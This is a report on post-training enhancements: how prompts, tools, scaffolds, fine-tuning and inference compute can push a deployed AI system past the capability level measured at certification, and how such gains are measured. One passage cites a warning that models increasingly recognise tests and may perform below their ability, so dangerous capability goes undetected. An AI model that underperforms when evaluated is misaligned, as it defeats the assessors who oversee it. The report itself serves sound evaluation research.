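# Post-training enhancements: how far an AI model can rise above its assessed capability level

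## What is assessed when an AI model is certified, and what can change afterwards?

A post-training enhancement is any change that makes an AI model perform better after pre-training, the large and costly first stage of its training. It can be anything from a better-worded instruction to months of further training on expert material. These enhancements matter for safety because companies and governments assess a model at one moment, with particular tools and a particular budget, while users keep finding ways to get better results from it. A test result that was accurate in January can be too low by August, even if nobody has changed the model itself. The size of the improvement affects how much a test should be trusted, and whether a limit on the most powerful models would also limit what people can do with them.

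### Models and systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces the *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is poor at following instructions.

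Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. They may give it worked examples to imitate, or let it attempt problems and reward successful attempts, such as code that runs correctly. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

After that, people use the model, a stage engineers call *inference*. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, but a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses far more computation than one that answers at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference.

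At the end of training, a developer has a file of weights. This file is the model, and it does nothing until other software loads it and gives it input. A *system* is the model together with its prompt (the instructions and questions it receives), its tools, its scaffold and its budget. The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. The budget is the amount of computation the model may use on a task, often counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The same file can be used in thousands of systems at once, and they will not all be equally capable.

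### What an assessment measures

An assessor cannot test a model's weights on their own, only a system that includes them. A capability assessment needs a set of tasks, a set-up in which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. If a decision depends on the result, the assessment also needs a threshold score at which the assessor would call the model dangerous.

One example is a study published in March 2024 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. The study used 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, or answering hard science questions with the help of a browser. The model ran in a scaffold that let it repeatedly choose between taking an action, such as running a command, and writing down a step of reasoning. Each task had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at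 least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The score was the success rate, weighted by task family.

In the same simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model, which had not been fine-tuned, scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%. After METR spent what it called nontrivial effort on better prompts, more tools and a way of choosing between candidate actions, the score was 38%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

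METR set no threshold because the tasks were not dangerous. If a regulator had set a limit of 25%, the base model would have passed and the June version would have failed, though both came from the same pre-training run. The assessed level is the capability an assessment measured with the prompts, tools and budget it used. It therefore describes the whole system, though people routinely attribute it to the model alone.

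A deployed system may also fall short of its assessed level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on tests than in practical work, because tests leave out many of the complications of real tasks. For an assessor who has to rule out a catastrophe, though, a score that is too low is the more serious mistake.

### Who certifies frontier models?

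"Certified" here means that an assessor, inside or outside the developer, has judged a version of a model acceptable to deploy. The United States and Britain have no public office that certifies frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), although the word suggests one.

The nearest American equivalent comes from President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Outsiders cannot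 easily judge what a pass would mean. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking outside validation. The White House finalised the accompanying framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

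Some observers think the voluntary label is false. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This is a fair description of the government's power, but permission to launch still falls short of certification, because the company does not get a published statement of what the government tested, in which set-up, and up to what level.

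Other arrangements certify something else, or nothing. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for an independent external auditor to check whether a company's internal controls work, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), which also reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, which public bodies can then verify, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. In December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, arguing that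 rules made by Britain alone could cut the country off from technology developed abroad (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

### The proposal for a cap

Some people want a much firmer rule, which would cap the capability of AI models at the highest level where current assurance methods work, until those methods improve. Assurance methods are the tests, audits and safeguards that give people outside a project good reason to believe its model is safe. The cap could be set as a level of capability, or as an amount of training computation used as a stand-in for capability.

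The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a version with legal force. A developer would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training), and only developers that met safety requirements could go ahead. A developer that satisfied the regulator could train a larger model, but if no developer could do so above some level of compute, the licensing requirement would act as a cap.

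Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a milder version of the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", with outside evaluators confirming that companies have taken adequate time over safeguards. He adds that pacing does not mean halting training. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but states that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

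A third option is to set the barrier later, at public release. Under Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, developers could build any model but could release only those that pass compulsory vetting.

A training licence depends on what a regulator expects a model to be able to do, and a release test measures what the model could do in the weeks before launch. Both happen too early to measure what people will later get the same weights to do.

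### How people enhance a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the known enhancements into five types: prompting, tool use, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. More inference compute now deserves an entry of its own. In brief:

- Prompting changes the text that goes into the model, for instance by adding a few solved examples or a request to work step by step.
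- Tools let the model act or look things up, through a web browser, say, or a command line.
- A better scaffold breaks a long job into parts, keeps notes and passes work between several copies of the model.
- Choosing among several answers means generating many attempts and keeping the best; METR's strongest set-up produced eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest.
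- Training on new data alters the weights themselves, usually by fine-tuning on examples that are better or more specialised than the earlier ones.
- More inference compute gives the model room to reason at greater length or to keep working on a task for longer.

The types of enhancement overlap. For example, picking the best of many attempts uses extra inference compute, and a model may need some fine-tuning before it handles a new tool well. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

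The cost of an improvement matters at least as much as its size, because cost determines who can make it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and a new prompt costs almost nothing. The research group Epoch AI concluded in its summary of the study that many more people can enhance a model than can pre-train one, so it is no longer enough for regulators to watch only the few organisations with vast computing resources.

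### Three ways past the assessed level

A hypothetical example shows how a deployed system can exceed the capability level that an assessor certified. In January, an assessor tests a model called Heron on 200 hacking exercises, giving it a command line, a plain prompt and 500,000 tokens per exercise. Heron solves 30% of the exercises, which is below the danger threshold of 50%, so the assessor certifies it.

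In February a colleague notices that the assessor's scaffold handled long outputs badly, which made Heron lose information it needed. With the fault repaired, Heron scores 38%. The model already had this capability when the certificate was signed, but the assessor failed to bring it out, so the certificate was wrong from the start. Such mistakes are easy to make. When METR ran GPT-4 in two open-source scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple program with the same model, and the ReAct version did very poorly until METR added its own handling of long outputs. A model may also perform below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could allow a dangerous capability to go undetected. The general remedy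 is better elicitation, the effort an assessor makes to draw out a model's best performance.

In May the developer fine-tunes Heron on a collection of solved security problems, adds a browser and doubles the token budget. The score rises to 46%. January's test, once corrected, accurately measured Heron as it was then, but customers are now using a different system under the same name. A rule could address this fairly directly by requiring a new test after any substantial update, because the developer knows what it changed and when. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in each company with access much like an employee's, and they could notice if the developer skipped the test.

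In August the improvement comes from outsiders. They can work through the developer's own service, where they supply their own prompts, tools and scaffolds and sometimes fine-tune the model for a fee. The developer can at least monitor that. Outsiders who have the weights, because the developer published them or a thief copied them, can retrain Heron as they like on their own machines. Nobody can recall published weights, and their safeguards are easier to remove. Suppose a group with a copy builds a scaffold designed for hacking, trains Heron to use it, and scores 55%. That puts the system over the threshold, and the assessor and developer may never find out.

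These cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that part of August's gain came from a prompting trick that nobody had thought of in January, but that works just as well on January's file. No assessor could have used the trick in January, so it seems more sensible to count as missed only what the methods known at the time would have brought out, even if the capability was arguably in the weights all along. By that standard, the January assessor could have found 8 of the 25 points between the first score and the last. The other 17 came from work that nobody had yet done, and the only protection against such gains is a safety margin, a gap kept in advance between the assessed level and the dangerous one. Heron had a margin of 20 points in January, and would have had 12 if the assessor's scaffold had worked.

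## How can gains of different kinds be measured on one scale?

Adding up Heron's gains made sense because every score came from the same 200 exercises. Published gains can rarely be added up this way because each team uses its own test. For example, one team reports that a web browser helps a model answer questions, while another reports that a new prompt helps with school mathematics.

A gain of ten percentage points can mean different things on different tests. If most of a test's questions are about equally hard, a slightly better model can answer many more of them. If the difficulty varies widely, the same gain may require a much better model. The meaning also depends on the starting score, since a rise from 10% to 20% removes a ninth of the errors, while a rise from 88% to 98% removes five-sixths. Some tests do not use percentages. Tests of language modelling, for example, often report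 perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so a lower figure is better.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain uses training compute as the common unit, because bigger training runs raise scores on most tests in a fairly regular way. In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues defined it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
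2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C' by C. The result, C'/C, is the compute-equivalent gain.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers split the compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance.

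Step 3 is the difficult one because it usually requires a model that nobody has trained. One way around this is to find an enhanced model that outperforms a larger model without the enhancement. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

The other way is to fit a curve to the scores of several unenhanced models and find the compute at which the curve reaches p*. In the simplest version, performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. An enhancement that adds d points is equivalent to d/b tenfold increases, so its gain is 10^(d/b). For example, if ten times the compute adds 10 points, an enhancement that adds 5 points has a gain of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

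### Two worked examples

The first example uses the lower bound. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI had versions of GPT-3 attempt 7,500 mathematical word problems, with 100 solutions to each. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called a verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had only the ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems.

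All the GPT-3 models saw 300 billion tokens in training, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The ratio of sizes, 175/6, is about 29. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at above 26, the ratio for a model of 6.7 billion parameters, which is the size they use for a similar GPT-3 model elsewhere in the survey. Both figures are only lower bounds, so the discrepancy is harmless. Training the verifier took about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original training, but each answer that uses it takes about 200 times as much computation as before.

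In the second example, a verifier trained as above learns only from whether the final answer is right, so it also learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In 2023 another OpenAI team had people check every step of the training solutions and trained the verifier on their judgements. This process-based feedback added about 8 points on a mathematics test. With the older kind of verifier, a model pre-trained with roughly 200 times more compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points, then by the formula a gain of 8 points is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

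Training the new verifier used only about 0.001% as much compute as pre-training, but it also required 800,000 human labels, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The survey's resource estimates count computation but not this kind of labour.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen enhancements, mostly applied to models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 on at least one test, and some had a gain above 20. The one-time compute needed to add an enhancement was typically under 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes under 0.01%. The compute needed to run the model often stayed the same but could rise about a hundredfold, or two hundredfold for the verifier. The table gives one example of each main kind of enhancement.

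| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of use (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which prompts the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
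| Agents | LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Above 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Verification | A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Instruction tuning | InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and preferences | Above 3,900 on following instructions; above 130 on some language tests; none on many others | About 0.31% | 1 |

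Gains from post-training enhancements are often narrow. Toolformer could use a translation system but showed no significant improvement in translation. Ten times more pre-training compute would probably have improved the model at nearly everything, so an enhancement that matches the effect of that compute on one test is usually less useful overall.

InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is the product of a gain of 30 from human demonstrations and a gain of 130 from human preferences, both measured by how often human judges preferred the model's answers. The second stage of training aimed directly at winning such comparisons, so a huge gain there is little evidence of what else the model could do.

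### How far can the estimates be trusted?

Davidson and colleagues used published results from other researchers instead of running their own experiments. Those researchers had designed their studies for other purposes, and Davidson and colleagues are open about the problems this caused.

In two cases, Davidson and colleagues had to compare models from different families. One involved Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the explanations of larger models and roughly matched ChatGPT in a broad range of areas. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train ChatGPT's model, so they estimated it at 4 to 24 times Orca's compute and settled on 10. The two models also differed in architecture and training data, so some of the apparent gain from fine-tuning may come from a better starting point.

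Another problem is that many of the models were not compute-optimal. The estimate for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM family, whose largest model had too little training data for its size. That model therefore scored lower than its compute should have allowed, so a smaller model using chain of thought could match it more easily. In an appendix, the survey repeats the calculation with newer and probably better-trained models. On seven of eight tests, the gain from chain of thought falls to between 1.2 and 2. Part of the drop comes from the choice of tests, since most of the new ones involved less mathematics. Still, the main table makes the technique look far more valuable than the appendix does.

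In the eighth test, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. The formula failed because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompt, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

The choice of tests probably also makes the enhancements look better than they are. Researchers tend to report tests on which their method does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a much larger model if their method wins it. The survey needed these comparisons, so it was less likely to include methods that lost them. It also generally keeps the highest gain it can calculate on each test. This is reasonable when every figure is a true lower bound, but if the figures are noisy, it favours those that are high by chance.

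#### The two estimates that should be ignored

The largest gain in the survey is 1,200,000, for Minerva on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical texts. It answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. On GSM8k, an easier set, the same combination of fine-tuning and repeated answering had a gain of 6.

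The direct comparison is sound enough. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which supports a gain above 67 from fine-tuning alone. The figure of a million comes from extending a straight line far beyond the data. PaLM's models spanned less than two tenfold steps of compute, and the estimate requires the line to hold for about six. The result is therefore very sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold step added twice as many points as the line assumes, the gain would be about 1,100. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high, and in their main table they report only that the gain is above 2,000 on two mathematics tests.

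The estimate of 400 for LATS has the same fault, but worse. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, LATS scored 71, which was 39 points higher than an older scaffold called ReAct. To convert this gain into compute, the survey used the 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plain prompts, and assumed that GPT-4 had ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. This gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the gap between the two models had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90, and with 10 points it would have been nearly 8,000. The compute ratio was also a guess, and because a straight line always fits two points perfectly, the fit can't show whether the relationship is linear. The survey's appendix recommends using at least three model sizes for this kind of fit.

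The estimate for process-based feedback also rests on two data points, but it is much safer because the 8-point gain falls inside the measured 20-point gap between two models. As long as more compute helps, the true value must lie between 1 and 200, whatever the shape of the curve.

#### Tasks that no bare model can do

Sometimes C' does not exist. The survey describes an agent, built from several copies of GPT-4, that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot. A model without tools produces only text, and no amount of extra pre-training would let it move a liquid, run code or look up today's news. The enhancement makes a large difference, but dividing C' by C cannot express it. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no estimate for several scaffolds, and suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. This is a problem for safety assessments,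 because many of the tasks that worry assessors need tools.

A milder version of the problem arises when more training helps only a little, because even a modest enhancement then looks equivalent to a vast amount of training compute.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the individual estimates are noisy but informative in aggregate. This is only partly convincing, because averaging reduces random errors but not errors in the same direction, and several of the errors here inflate the gains. Many of the figures, however, are lower bounds, which tend to understate the gains. The survey shows that cheap changes could match a tenfold increase in training compute on tests that suited them, but not that a typical enhancement does so in general.

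### Newer measurements

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method in 2025 to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of related models rather than a straight line, because no score can exceed 100%. On GPQA diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's o1 performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times as much training compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central figure of around 10.

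This analysis is an improvement but still not a controlled experiment. Epoch had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For example, o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The gain also combines the effects of extra training and of writing far more before answering. Epoch compared versions of Claude and attributed roughly half the gain to each. About 10% of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

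Other work casts doubt on assigning any technique a single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies pre-training methods, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale. A technique may save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one, so a single number gives the gain at only one scale. Davidson and colleagues had noticed a related ambiguity. The gain could measure how much more compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one, or how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match an unenhanced one. These two measures differ if the gain changes with scale.

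The choice of reference models also affects the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Its estimate was 4 times less when it used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to convert compute to capability, and 20 times less when it used LLaMA 3.1. Extra compute seemed to help less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so better methods accounted for more of the estimated progress. This work also concerns general progress rather than enhancements to a finished model, but any compute-equivalent gain depends on a similar estimate of how much capability rises with compute.

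Davidson and colleagues wanted an experiment that trains one family of models at many sizes and tests each with and without an enhancement. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, offered background for such experiments but, by its own account, contained a lot of guesswork. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes close to the design they wanted. It covers 10 model sizes and 11 pre-training budgets and measures how well the models solve puzzles before and after fine-tuning.

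Fine-tuning on plain solutions raised the single-attempt success rate at every scale. But with 16 attempts per puzzle, its advantage shrank as the models grew, and fine-tuning on solutions that included written reasoning did better. Even in a tidy experiment, the size of the gain depends on the model's scale and the number of attempts. The largest compute budget was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the 10^25 threshold in ControlAI's licensing proposal, so it is risky to apply the results to frontier models. As of December 2026, there appears to be no controlled measurement of compute-equivalent gains from post-training enhancements near frontier scale.

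### Time horizon

The other common scale uses human working time instead of training compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the system is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures only human time, and AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

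To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives each task to the AI system six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 6 and β is 1, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. An enhancement that raised α to 7 would double both.

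Time horizons can measure agents that compute-equivalent gain can't. METR always tests a model inside a scaffold with tools, so an assessor can run the same model in two scaffolds and compare the time horizons, without having to imagine a training run. The result is also easier to relate to danger, since "can do most of what an expert hacker does in a day" means more to a regulator than a multiple of training compute.

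But horizons are easy to overinterpret. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who does not know the project. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, even near the 50% horizon. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

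Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor may not always represent an equal improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An enhancement that multiplied a weak model's horizon by five could be a smaller achievement than one that doubled a strong model's.

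The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The ratio between two scaffolds' horizons should likewise be more reliable than the horizons in hours, because an error that makes all the tasks look longer affects both scaffolds.

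A ratio can still mislead when few tasks determine it. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could lengthen the horizon considerably. A developer could also fine-tune a model on similar exercises and improve its horizon more than its general ability. METR (2026) acknowledged that, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon. An enhancement that helped only with hard tasks might then seem to make the model less reliable on easier ones.

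The best models are also too capable for METR's existing tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore weak evidence about work that requires judgement.

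Both scales leave out how much computation a system uses on each task. Two systems can have the same time horizon, or the same compute-equivalent gain, even if one uses 80 times as much computation per task as the other. That difference could determine whether an enhancement is worthwhile for a company with millions of customers, but it may not matter to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

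Converting one scale into the other would be useful, particularly for anyone who wants to know what a limit on training compute means in practice. *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* tried to do this with early models, and its title gives the proposed conversion rate. A later comment on the post abandoned the data because horizons had grown faster since reasoning models arrived and nobody outside the companies had accurate figures for the compute behind recent models.

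## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds add?

Prompts, tools and scaffolds can improve a model's results without changing its weights. In some careful comparisons, a different scaffold made no detectable difference, while in others it roughly tripled the score. What the model lacked in the weaker set-up explains most of this variation.

### What a scaffold does in one cycle

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever it needs to know about a job must be in the text it receives each time. The most it can take in at once is its *context window*. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing. A typical scaffold repeats these steps:

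1. It puts together the input: general instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It sends all this to the model, which writes some reasoning and names an action, such as running the program's tests.
3. It finds the action in the model's reply and carries it out, usually on an isolated computer where mistakes do little harm.
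4. It adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the record. If the record no longer fits in the context window, it deletes or summarises part of it.
5. It stops if the model has declared the job finished or the budget has run out. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

Every step can go wrong. The scaffold may misread the action, cut off the key line of an error message, or stop too early. Long jobs also use many tokens, because the scaffold resends the whole record in every cycle. If each cycle adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the twentieth cycle sends 40,000 tokens, and all twenty send a total of 420,000.

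*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of coding agents and shows how much their designs differ. SWE-agent gives the model 35 tools, while Aider gives it none. mini-swe-agent sends the full history every time, while OpenHands condenses it. Some scaffolds run a fixed series of steps once instead of looping. The choices also interact. In Aider, the user directs the work and can point to the file that needs changing, so the model doesn't have to search for it. In OpenHands, the model directs the work, so a poor search tool could ruin the whole attempt.

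### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR's March 2024 study was an early controlled attempt to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of training. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%, and METR's own improvements raised it to 38%. METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one let the model run commands and Python code. The next used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests. The third added web browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning, and the most elaborate also had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. METR used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 throughout, so the rise from 30% to 38% came without any change to the main model. However, the second model was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4, so the rise was not purely due to scaffolding. Adding the second model also roughly doubled the number of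 tokens used.

Both scores had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be from zero to about 16 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold added about as much as OpenAI's fine-tuning did. By that rough comparison, METR's scaffolding added around a third as much as a new model generation.

METR listed several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. This selection probably exaggerates the differences between agents of about that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompts would probably have raised the 5%.

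The estimates might also be too low. OpenAI had presumably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary work, so there could be more room for easy improvements on dangerous tasks, which the study did not cover. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not try several obvious techniques. It also put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents and reused those techniques on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This probably made the gap between the two generations look too wide, and the scaffolding gain too small a fraction of it.

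METR tentatively concluded that a model's capability is hard to raise dramatically once a developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though METR still expected substantial headroom to remain. Assessors can draw a firmer lesson from the base model's result. Testing a base model in an agent loop reveals very little about what it could do after some fine-tuning, because a model that has not learned to follow instructions can hardly use a scaffold at all.

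### Comparisons that found small differences

METR revisited the question in February 2026 because readers doubted its time horizons. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate them. Sceptics thought that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex must do much better, since both companies have tuned these commercial coding agents for their own models.

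METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the resulting time horizons with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two performed about equally. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

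The test was reasonably careful. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial agents did much worse, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. It also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed a bigger budget, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed. However, METR used GPT-5 rather than the version that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex, and it thought that minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might bring moderate improvements.

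One reason for the result is that people normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Claude Code instructs the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and in one run Opus 4.5 completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

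Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used two models to compare three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They gave every attempt 15 minutes and nearly the same instructions.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
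| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Scaffolds using the same model differed in success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and with only 50 tasks, most of the gaps could be chance. The paper's separate table of failures also gives slightly fewer solved tasks in four of the six cases, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The shared instructions may also have made the scaffolds more alike than they are in ordinary use.

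The difference in tokens looks much larger, at about 40-fold between Goose and OpenCode, but Vats and Golev accept that part of it may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per cycle with Qwen, which is suspiciously low for a program that has to send its instructions and history each time. The figures for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which were both taken from the same kind of record, differ by less than a factor of two.

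They also cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older set of command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, while the number of input tokens differed 65-fold. So the large difference in cost and the small difference in success are probably real, even if the figure of 40 is wrong.

Scaffolds with similar average scores can behave differently. When Goose got stuck, it tended to stop. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its permitted cycles, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 38% for each of the other two. These figures come from only 16 attempts per scaffold, but they suggest that an average over many tasks can mislead safety assessors, who usually care about one narrow kind of task.

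Using more agents may mostly save time. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an experiment in which agents had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. A team of five agents reached a score of 0.6 in about half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent that could create helpers while working was slower than the team but finished with the highest score. Both arrangements used more tokens than a single agent to reach a given score.

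### ARC-AGI-3

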